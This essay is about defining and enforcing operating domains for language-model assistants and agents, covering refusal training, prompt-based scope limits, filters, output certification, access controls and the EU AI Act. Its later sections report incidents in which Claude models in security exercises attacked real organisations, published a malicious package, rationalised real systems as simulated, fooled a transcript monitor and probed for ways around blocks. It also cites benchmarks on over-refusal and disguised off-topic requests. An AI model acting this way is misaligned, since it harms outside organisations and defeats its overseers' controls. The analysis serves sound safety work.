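An ODD monitor could not check most of these entries. The taxi's rain limit is either met or not met at any moment, but "race" in the skin-cancer example prompts the assessor to consider who might be harmed. Sometimes an assessor can turn such an entry into a condition. For example, software could measure skin tone in each photograph and reject those outside the range the developer tested the classifier on. The taxonomy helps people find the conditions they need, but they still have to write them.

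### Hazards that depend on the function

Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed a separate guard for each micro-ODD, reach a similar conclusion by considering hazards. For them, assurance means justifying a claim that harmful failures are rarer than some limit, so it has to start from a list of hazards. If a system has a specific function, engineers can predict many of its hazards from that function and its setting. They can also ask what an incompetent or malicious person might do in the same job. Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter bot that learned from its conversations, began repeating racist material within a day because hostile users had taught it to. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated this.

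Limiting a system to a narrow function also removes hazards. A medical advice system doesn't need to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons, so its builders can make such queries impossible.

Engineers would have to consider every function a general-purpose model might perform and every setting in which it might do so. Bloomfield and Rushby add that such a model will face more demands than any single application built on it. So it should perhaps meet a higher standard, even though that standard is harder to meet.

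More testing does not solve this problem if the failures are varied enough. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which two systems each have one serious failure per million demands. The first has 100 faults, each of which appears once in 100 million demands. The second has 100,000 faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion. In a billion test demands, each fault of the first system appears about ten times. For the second system, the expected number of appearances per fault is

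$$10^9 \times 10^{-11} = 0.01,$$

so the testers find only about 1% of the faults. Repairing everything they found would make the first system nearly flawless and leave the second almost as dangerous as before. A model that people use for thousands of different purposes is more likely to resemble the second.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assurance is impossible "without knowing the application context and potential system hazards". They still want developers to make general-purpose models as reliable as possible, and they recommend providing programming interfaces, or "hooks", that let the builders of each application attach their own guards.

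However, knowing a system's function does not make every hazard obvious. Jatho and colleagues, cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, analysed a machine-learning system for monitoring prescriptions and found previously unrecognised hazards arising from its social and institutional setting.

### World states and degrees of autonomy

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, come closer to conditions that a monitor can check. Their subject is language model agents, which plan a task and then carry it out through software tools or a robot. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be all the states of the world that an agent could reach. The ODD is the subset in which someone has certified the agent to act:

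$$\mathcal{W}_{\text{ODD}} \subseteq \mathcal{W}.$$

Bensalem and colleagues describe these states along five dimensions. The physical dimension covers layout and obstacles, and the perceptual one covers visibility and which sensors are working. The contextual dimension includes the time of day and how many people are present. These first three follow existing ODD standards such as ISO 34503. Bensalem and colleagues add governance, meaning who has authorised what and where, and social context, such as privacy and restricted roles. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it.

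An agent inside its ODD may still need limits on how freely it acts. Bensalem and colleagues call these limits the autonomy envelope:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat w) = (L, \Pi, H),$$

where $\hat w$ is the estimated state of the world, $L$ the level of autonomy, $\Pi$ the set of permitted actions and tools, and $H$ the longest the agent may continue before a checkpoint. The envelope can shrink as conditions get worse, well before an ODD exit.

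Their example is a robot in an elderly-care facility. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. Three layers of software check the plan at different times:

- The user layer examines the plan before the robot observes the building. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, or one that takes an active camera through a bathroom.
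- The operational layer compares current conditions with the ODD. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so it blocks that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still inside the ODD, provided that the robot keeps to a speed limit.
- The functional layer controls movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm as it hands over the water. In Room 18, where furniture blocks the delivery point, it sends an updated map of obstacles back to the operational layer.

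Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer could do all of this, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Nothing in the caregiver's instruction reveals that Room 15 is in use. The probability that a task is safe is then a product of three probabilities, each conditional on the earlier layers having worked:

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O\mid U} \cdot p_{F\mid OU}.$$

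If each of the three probabilities is 99%, their product is about 97%, or three unsafe tasks in a hundred. A care home would need much higher probabilities, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate them properly. Standard statistical methods assume independent samples, but each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones. Replacing the language model would also require new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues argue for their architecture but do not test it.

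The robot is also a relatively easy case because it has a location, a speed and sensors. An assistant that only reads and writes text has few physical conditions to check, so its domain depends mostly on records, permissions and the people using it.

### A medication assistant and an open chatbot

Suppose that a hospital builds an assistant on a general-purpose language model to help staff prescribe drugs. Here is an invented domain for it, next to an attempt at one for an open chatbot that uses the same model:

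| Attribute | Medication assistant | Measurable at run time? | Open chatbot | Measurable at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Doctor, nurse or pharmacist on shift | Yes, from the login and rota | Any adult | Partly, from a stated or estimated age |
| Subject | An adult inpatient and a drug on the hospital's list | Yes, from the patient record and drug code | Any lawful subject | Partly, from a classifier's estimate |
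| Task | Look up a dose, check for interactions or draft an order | Yes, from a menu | Any request for help | There is no limit to check |
| Information | Weight on record, kidney test no more than 48 hours old | Presence and age, but not accuracy | Whatever the user types | Length and language, but not accuracy |
| Purpose | Treating this patient | Partly, from ward assignments | Any harmless purpose | No |
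| Actions | Draft an order for a clinician to sign | Yes, from software permissions | Write text and search the web | Yes, from software permissions |

Most of the assistant's domain fits into a statement like the taxi's. Let $u$ be the user, $a$ the patient's age, $d$ the drug, $t$ the task and $k$ the number of hours since the last kidney test:

$$D(c) = (u \in U) \wedge (a \ge 18) \wedge (d \in F) \wedge (t \in T) \wedge (k \le 48),$$

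where $U$ is the staff on shift, $F$ the hospital's drug list and $T$ the three permitted tasks. If a nurse asks for a draft order for a 71-year-old whose last kidney test was 60 hours ago, $D(c)$ is false. The assistant then declines and refers the nurse to the duty pharmacist. With an autonomy envelope, the hospital could write a wider domain in which an old test result removes only the ability to draft orders, so that the nurse can still look up the standard dose.

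The fallback can itself harm a patient by delaying an antibiotic. Many exits from the operating domain can also happen at once, as when a storm reaches a fleet of taxis. If the laboratory's computer stops sending results, every patient's kidney test will be out of date within two days, and one pharmacist will receive all the requests.

The domain can also miss a hazard. Suppose someone recorded a patient's weight as 154 kg when it was 154 pounds, or about 70 kg. At 5 mg per kilogram, the assistant drafts an order for 770 mg instead of 350 mg, and every condition in $D(c)$ is true. Transcribing dictated notes can add errors too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-to-text system, sometimes inserts phrases that nobody spoke, which in medical records can produce an incorrect list of drugs. An inserted drug would pass the monitor's check if it were on the hospital's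 list. But a hospital can add a condition for each of these problems, such as a comparison with the patient's previous weight.

The chatbot's developer has a harder problem. Whether a use is harmful depends mostly on the user's purpose, whether what the user has typed is true, and what happens after the answer, and the chatbot's software cannot measure these directly. The developer could easily write a domain that software can check perfectly, such as English prompts of under 2,000 words with no tools, but it would include both a request for a birthday poem and a question about combining two sedatives. A monitor for that domain would not track the variables that matter.

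### Four objections

Text lacks an obvious scale of the kind that rain has. This is a problem for approaches such as the kernel method of Christensen and colleagues, which requires a distance between any two conditions. Differences in wording are a poor measure of that distance, since "give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" differ by one character, while two requests for the same dose may share almost no words. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no adequate measure of distance yet exists for the meanings that language models handle.

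The medication assistant largely avoids this difficulty because its boundary is defined by drug codes, ages and times. The model may still read free text, but the monitor does not have to interpret it. This works for jobs whose important facts are already in a database. A legal advice line has few such facts, so its builders would have to rely on a classifier to estimate what each conversation is about.

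The same request can also serve different purposes. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a user asks a language model to rewrite some text, and a guard cannot determine whether the user is a non-native speaker or a plagiarist. They consider this "next to impossible" for a general-purpose tool that lacks information about its context. An application can supply some of that information. They point out that Khanmigo, Khan Academy's teaching assistant built on a language model, has mechanisms to detect this kind of abuse.

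In the hospital, when a nurse who has logged in and opened a patient record asks about a dangerous dose, the most likely reason is treatment, though the login and record don't prove it. The hospital already trusts the nurse with the drugs themselves, so answering the question adds little risk.

A commercial objection is that people pay for generality. They like being able to get help with a letter, a spreadsheet and a rash in a single conversation. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in a guide to legal definitions of general-purpose AI, note that developers would probably have to train and tune a different model for each high-risk setting, and that these models would no longer be general-purpose.

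The best reply is to bound each application and leave the model general. One model can then run a hospital's medication assistant and an airline's booking service, each with its own domain, much as a car's motorway and parking features have separate ODDs. Every application would need its own assessment. If a company identified 300 uses and each assessment took one person two months, the work would take 50 person-years. A large developer could staff that, but the list would leave out every use that nobody had thought of, and such uses are much of the appeal of an open chatbot.

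Bounding applications does not help when someone builds one without bounds. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the model without a login, a menu or a limit on tools. A hospital can still build a well-bounded assistant on such a model, and its patients get the full benefit, but the domain it specifies applies only to its own software. If a capability is dangerous no matter who uses it, the developer has to deal with it before releasing the weights.

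### Who has to make the case

If the operating domain is defined for the application, the safety case must be too, and the hospital or the company that sells it the assistant has to make it. It is reasonable for the application's builder to carry most of this burden, because the builder knows the users, the records and the consequences of a mistake.

The builder cannot do this alone, because it usually has no access to the training data and may not know when the developer has changed the model. By Bensalem and colleagues' reasoning, every change of model requires new evidence, so a supplier that switches models twice a year has to repeat its tests each time. The developer should therefore give the builder test results, notice of changes and the hooks that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Lenhart and colleagues report a stronger view among advocates of strict regulation, who emphasise that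 developers know the most about how their models were trained and what harm the models could do.

An open chatbot is an application too, often offered by the model's developer, who then has nobody else to pass the burden to. The developer could defend a lower standard for most conversations, since an error in a recipe rarely does much harm, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some uses need only modest confidence. But it would then have to separate those conversations from the ones about sedatives, which again raises the problem of judging topic and purpose from free text.

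### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It regulates AI systems largely according to their intended purpose and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Lenhart and colleagues write that the European Commission built its 2021 proposal around intended purpose. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators had to fit tools with many shifting purposes into that framework, and they negotiated over how until the last minute.

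The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use" in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. (A provider is, roughly, the organisation that puts a system on the market under its own name.) This is close to an ODD, although listing conditions in a manual does not ensure that they hold during use. A general-purpose model, by contrast, is one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that others can build into their own systems. Its provider must document the model and give information to those who build on it. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risk and report serious incidents.

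A system built on such a model counts as high-risk if it has a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives scoring exams, sorting CVs and assessing credit as examples. Lawyers have disagreed about how to classify a chatbot that can do all three. According to CEE Legal Matters, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance argues that designing a system for a high-risk use is different from not preventing one. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it.

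The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put more of the responsibility on the provider. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. This reading fits the Act's definition better than DLA Piper's does, since the definition refers to the use the provider intends. Under this reading, a provider has to state a domain if it wants to avoid the high-risk rules. But the guidelines are only a draft, issued for consultation in May 2026, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

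The provider's duties can also pass to someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Lenhart and colleagues cite Boine and Rolnick's example of a schoolteacher who decides to grade students with a language model. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the required paperwork. A school would struggle to produce a safety case for a model it did not build.

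Providers also have some freedom in how they describe a system's purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies when part of a product counts as a "safety component", one of the routes to high-risk status. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant only for convenience or user assistance. A provider might therefore prefer to call its medication checker a convenience. This might not work, because the amended definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* also refers to components whose malfunction endangers health or safety.

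The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as exam scoring, will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Developers already have legal duties for their general-purpose models, but the high-risk duties that depend on a system's purpose are still at least a year away.

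## Enforcing an operating domain on a general-purpose model

The hospital in the earlier example can write its assistant's domain as a logical statement, but the underlying language model can still do tasks outside that domain, such as writing sonnets. To keep the model within the domain, the hospital or its supplier can use training, prompt instructions, filters on requests, limits on answers, and limits on the tools, data and networks the model can use.

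### Training a model to refuse

Developers can fine-tune a general model on two sets of examples: permitted requests paired with good answers, and other requests paired with refusals. No separate component checks anything at run time. If the training works, the model itself refuses requests outside its domain.

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared this method with several others on a small Mistral model. The simplest was an instruction to refuse irrelevant requests, which all the other methods included. Preference training taught the model to prefer a refusal to an answer, or the reverse, depending on the request. "Circuit breakers" scrambled the model's internal representation of unwanted requests. A probe, a small separate classifier, used the model's internal activity to determine whether to refuse.

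In one experiment the permitted requests were language tasks such as summarising, and the forbidden examples were mathematics and programming. In the other, the two groups changed places. The researchers also tested kinds of request that appeared in neither group, which the model should have refused:

| Method | Language permitted: valid requests refused | Language permitted: new kinds of request accepted | Maths permitted: valid requests refused | Maths permitted: new kinds of request accepted |
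|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 10% | 58% | 16% | 72% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| Preference training | 1% | 46% | 1% | 22% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 21% | 16% | 4% |
| Probe | 19% | 9% | 4% | 7% |

The fine-tuned model refused at least 95% of forbidden requests of the kinds it had trained on, so most of its failures were on new kinds. The rules "refuse mathematics" and "refuse everything except language tasks" can fit the same training examples, much as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun. Fine-tuning worked much better when the forbidden examples were more varied. Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when variety is high and circuit breakers when it is low, although circuit breakers were hard to tune.

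The model is small and old, so the table is better evidence about the methods than about current models. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour well beyond the subject of the training data, as work on emergent misalignment found, so the developer has to retest the model afterwards.

### Instructions in the prompt

Most businesses that build on a general-purpose model cannot retrain it, so they describe the domain in a system prompt, instructions the model receives before the user's request. The model then has to check each request against these instructions while also being helpful.

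In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well system prompts keep a model to its assigned job. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and should not do, supplied a standard reply for off-topic requests and gave examples of refusals. Each assistant then received 50 valid requests in English and 3,351 off-topic exam questions. A language model also rewrote the exam questions to look like part of the assistant's job without changing what they asked. For example, a history question might be presented as part of a quiz for new bank staff.

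These are the error rates for some of the models in English:

| Model | Valid requests refused | Plain off-topic questions accepted | Disguised off-topic questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
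| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

The benchmark combines these rates into one score, which hides large differences between models. Mistral scored 80% and Qwen-3 78%, but Mistral refused more than a quarter of valid requests, while Qwen-3 refused almost none and accepted most of the disguised questions.

Which model is better depends on how common off-topic requests are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are plainly off-topic. At the rates in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro would accept almost none of the 200 but refuse about 514 valid requests. Claude Opus 4.1 would accept about ten off-topic requests and refuse 19 valid ones. Most hospitals would probably prefer Claude Opus 4.1 in this case, unless answering those ten requests could do serious harm.

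Answering one off-topic question can also make a model less likely to refuse later ones. In a test on a human resources assistant, Lei and colleagues first gave each model a disguised off-topic question that it was likely to accept. Llama-3.3's refusal rate then fell from 99.6% to 53.0% on plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% on disguised ones. Mistral still refused nearly all plain questions but far fewer disguised ones than before. A developer could limit this effect by starting a new conversation after a violation, if something other than the model detects it.

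Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each user request made some models refuse far more disguised questions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate on these questions rose from 4% to 85%, and it still accepted 98% of valid requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also refused far more disguised questions, but the share of valid requests it refused rose from 3% to 43%. Developers therefore need to measure again, after any change to the prompt, how often the model answers disguised questions and how often it refuses valid requests.

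A bank loses little when its assistant answers a history question, so Lei and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control". But if a safety case relies on the assistant staying in scope, the assistant's instructions have to work on disguised requests too. The strongest 2025 models did well on this benchmark's disguised requests, although the researchers also found another rewording that got past two leading models.

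### Filters on requests

A filter is a separate program that checks each request before the main model does. If the filter classifies the request as outside the domain, the system returns a fixed message without running the main model, so the user cannot use that request to persuade the main model to answer.

The filter still has to infer the subject and purpose from the text, so a well-disguised request can get past it too. It can also block valid requests. For example, a filter that rejects questions about lethal doses might block a pharmacist checking a prescription if it has no access to the user's role or the open patient record.

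The probe in Yunis and colleagues' experiments filters requests using the main model's internal activity instead of the words. It accepted few new kinds of off-topic request, but in one experiment it refused 19% of valid requests.

### A provable limit on answers

The system can also check an answer after the model writes it. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical guarantee to this check. Its method compares the main model's probabilities with those of a small "guide" model trained from scratch on only text from the domain.

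Let $L(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the main model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $G(y)$ the probability that the guide assigns to the same answer without seeing the prompt. Let $N$ be the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the answer. The system releases the answer only if

$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN,$$

where $k$ sets how strict the test is. If the answer fails, the system generates another, and after $T$ failures it declines to answer.

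An answer can pass only if $L(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN}G(y)$. Each attempt therefore releases that particular answer with at most this probability, and for the whole system $M$, with up to $T$ attempts,

$$M(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN}\,T\,G(y).$$

The prompt $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so no wording of a request can raise the probability of that answer above the limit.

For a small illustration, suppose that the main model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is medical and 0.01 if it is about tax fraud. The main model's probability per token is then 2 times the guide's for the medical answer and 10 times for the other. Setting $k=2$ permits a ratio of up to 4, so the medical answer passes and the tax answer fails. With one attempt, the limits are

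$$4^{10}\times 0.05^{10}\approx 10^{-7} \quad\text{and}\quad 4^{10}\times 0.01^{10}\approx 10^{-14}.$$

The main model alone would give each answer with probability $10^{-10}$. The limit does not affect the medical answer, but it makes the tax answer at least 10,000 times less likely, even if a user finds a prompt that gets the tax answer past the test.

The guarantee limits the probability of each exact answer separately, but the same advice can be worded in many ways. If a trillion wordings each had a limit of $10^{-14}$, their combined probability could be as high as 1%. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot add up the limits over every forbidden answer. They instead report the highest limit in a sample of off-topic answers, which does not limit the overall chance that the model leaves the domain.

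In the medical test, the main model was Llama-3-8B and the guide was about one-fortieth its size. The guide had trained on roughly 200,000 medical questions and answers, and the off-topic answers came from a general reading-comprehension dataset. Used as an ordinary detector, the comparison rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of valid ones. Guaranteeing that no off-topic answer in the sample had a probability above $10^{-5}$ meant refusing 15% of valid answers.

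The limits also lowered scores on a medical benchmark, where an answer counted as correct only if the system would also release it. The unrestricted model scored 73.4%, compared with 66.7% under a limit of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% under a limit of $10^{-10}$. Allowing more attempts reduced refusals and loosened the limit only slightly, but each extra attempt adds computing time.

Using the guide alone would be simpler, but its answers are much worse than the combined system's. It is also not capable enough to check whether an answer is right, so a wrong dose may pass because it is still medical text. Because the guide does not take the prompt as input, it also accepts some answers that don't fit the question. In Emde and colleagues' example, "Once a year" is a reasonable reply about tax returns but terrible advice about showering. They describe the method as "shushing" a model rather than aligning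 it. In the hospital, the method could keep tax advice out of the assistant's answers, but the dose would need a separate check.

### From answers to actions

An agent that runs commands can leave its domain without writing anything off-topic. Benchmarks from 2026 therefore test whether agents keep their actions within a stated scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 tasks, each with and without a stated boundary. Depending on the model, automatic checks found violations in 4% to 32% of the runs with a boundary. The estimates rose to between 13% and 66% when a judge with the full context also reviewed runs. Skill at the tasks did not predict compliance with the boundary, so a developer has to measure the two separately.

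Many violations probably involve no bad intent. *SABER* (2026) tested coding agents in working software projects. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had harmful outcomes in 54.7% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 had them in 63.9%. Misunderstanding the task accounted for 48% of the harmful runs, about twice as many as obeying malicious instructions hidden in the material.

A scope can also grow during the work. *Beyond Automation* (2026) studied people who used language models in authorised security tests. In one case, a model suggested a network outside the agreed scope and the person selected that option. The model treated the selection as permission and continued even after identifying the network as outside the original agreement.

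A second model can review each action before it runs. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested such checkers on 143 actions outside the agreed scope and 84 authorised ones. Every checker missed fewer violations when it received an explicit statement of the scope. When the agents received the statement too, none of them proposed a command outside it. This result is better than *ScopeBench*'s, but the tasks were ordinary requests, and the researchers had derived complete scope statements from the correct answers. A real user would have to write the statement and might leave something out.

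Access controls in ordinary software are a firmer barrier because they don't depend on a model's judgement. They check the account making a request, the operation requested and the file or network address it would affect, and block the operation if the rules don't permit it. The hospital can give its assistant an account that can draft orders but not sign them, and can block every network connection except the one to the patient records. It could also withdraw permissions as conditions worsen, as in Bensalem and colleagues' autonomy envelope.

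These controls fail if an administrator grants too much access, if the software has a flaw, or if the settings differ from what everyone thinks they are. They also don't prevent harmful uses of permitted operations, such as drafting an order for the wrong dose.

### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and everyone assumed this was true, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet open. The limit on internet access therefore existed only in the prompts. The prompts also did not say which systems the models could attack.

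In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. To test this, the researchers showed each output from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier context. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated its evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

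The researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger evidence. Explicitly telling the model that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

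Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, recognising that its target was a real company but assuming that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. The model touched the company's system in 69% of replays, which fell to 23% when a notice on the system said that access was not permitted, and to zero with a firm prohibition from the operator. A monitor for such an exercise therefore has to check whether the model has permission to use a system as well as whether the system is real.

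In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The September assessment also found two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning about evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. The replays support the September assessment. A sealed network would have prevented the incidents, but a false prompt does not explain why Mythos 5 carried on after stating in its reasoning that the systems might be real.

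An independent check could have found the open connection before the models started work. For example, a small program could have tried to contact an outside address from inside the test environment. It would have needed to try from every machine, because one model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. During the run, a network monitor could have blocked any connection to an address that wasn't on a list of the exercise's own addresses.

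This kind of check has the advantage that the model's reasoning cannot influence it. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning in the transcript led it to treat the systems as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. For another incident, the monitor flagged nothing even without the reasoning, possibly because the transcript alone did not show that anyone had been harmed. A list of permitted addresses would have supplied the missing information.

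Runs need monitoring even when the environment has been tested beforehand. Earlier in July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) therefore asks the company's testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. If a model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

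The same guidance recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas the claim becomes false. But an instruction can become less effective as the work goes on. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns separated the reminder from that action. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a single instruction at the start would be a weak safeguard.

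### Refusing and stopping

A chatbot's refusal often serves the same purpose as a driverless car's minimal risk condition, because nothing outside the conversation has changed. Refusing is a good fallback if the user can get help elsewhere.

An agent may already have changed something by the time it stops. Suppose the hospital lets an agent switch 40 patients from one blood thinner to another by cancelling each old order and then creating a new one. A monitor halts the agent after it cancels the old order for the 25th patient. The first 24 patients have the new drug and the last 15 still have the old one. The 25th has no blood thinner at all, so stopping at once is the most dangerous response for that patient.

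The hospital can avoid this by making the two changes a single transaction, which the database carries out completely or not at all. The agent can then stop safely between patients, and the pharmacist can use a list of completed switches to see where to resume. Other actions are harder to reverse. If the agent has emailed patients about their new drug, cancelling the switch will not unsend the emails. The designer therefore has to choose stopping points before the work begins and decide who takes over at each one.

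Operators cannot rely on agents to refuse before doing damage. In the *SABER* tests, models rarely made a justified refusal before unsafe execution began. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a coding agent that broke an explicit constraint by changing a configuration file, after which the system failed to start. A monitor that halted the agent after that change would have left the system broken, so a fallback for this case has to restore the old file.

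Giving a model permission to end a task can help. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a research model started attacking other systems after its assigned target shut down. The researchers replayed the run with an added instruction telling the model it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model then quit within four turns of discovering the shutdown every time. In replays that started later, when the model was already considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

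The model also needs a working way to end the task. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outside organisation's machine. Developers should test the stop command as carefully as any safety-critical component, and should check beforehand that the task is possible.

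An agent that does not choose to stop still needs an outside monitor. Anthropic's monitor for evaluations ends the whole task, which is reasonable in a test that nobody depends on. The "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead blocks a single action and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else. After three blocks in a row, it asks the user. This suits unfinished work better, but it gives an agent with a wrong goal several chances to find another way to pursue it.

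### Limited access and a wrong goal

Access controls can limit the harm from a wrong goal even if the developer does not know what the goal is. Let $\Pi$ be the actions that the controls permit, $R(\Pi)$ all the outcomes that the agent could bring about with them, and $h(w)$ the harm in outcome $w$. If the controls hold, then

$$\text{harm} \le \max_{w\in R(\Pi)} h(w).$$

This formula does not include the agent's goal. An agent whose goal is to get a high score by any means has the same worst case as one whose goal is to help the hospital, if they have the same permissions. Restricting access is therefore more dependable than trying to detect a wrong goal from an agent's behaviour.

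The limit is useful only if it is low. An agent that can only draft orders for a clinician to check can do limited harm, but one that maintains the hospital's records needs permission to change them, and with that permission it could corrupt every record. More useful agents tend to need broader permissions, so their worst case tends to be worse.

The formula also assumes that the controls work, and a wrong goal can lead an agent to look for gaps in them. Heavy rain may exceed a taxi's limit, but it doesn't change in response to the taxi's rain sensor. When Anthropic replayed the incidents with auto mode's blocks in place, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions to get around the blocks, whereas Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The attempts the researchers saw were simple and were also blocked, but a more capable agent might find a gap the designers missed.

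Changing what the model tends to do requires different work. Anthropic compared the final version of Mythos 5 with one that had received more training on tasks where the right response is to accept a limit or give up. On a 1-to-10 scale where lower is better, the median score for biased reasoning was 2 with the extra training and 4 without it. Anthropic had released a version trained without some of these tasks, partly because its staff found it more usable, and now considers that a mistake.

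Newer models behave better but still need the controls. In a simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to apply to ordinary use, because the test was designed to provoke misbehaviour and the models were right when they concluded that it was a simulation.

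A restriction can also hide a wrong goal by removing the opportunity to act on it. If an agent works for a year on an isolated network without causing harm, the developer learns that the isolation worked, but not how the agent would behave with internet access. A log of blocked attempts is better evidence, because if the agent repeatedly tried to reach outside systems, the developer has a reason to keep the network closed and retrain the model.
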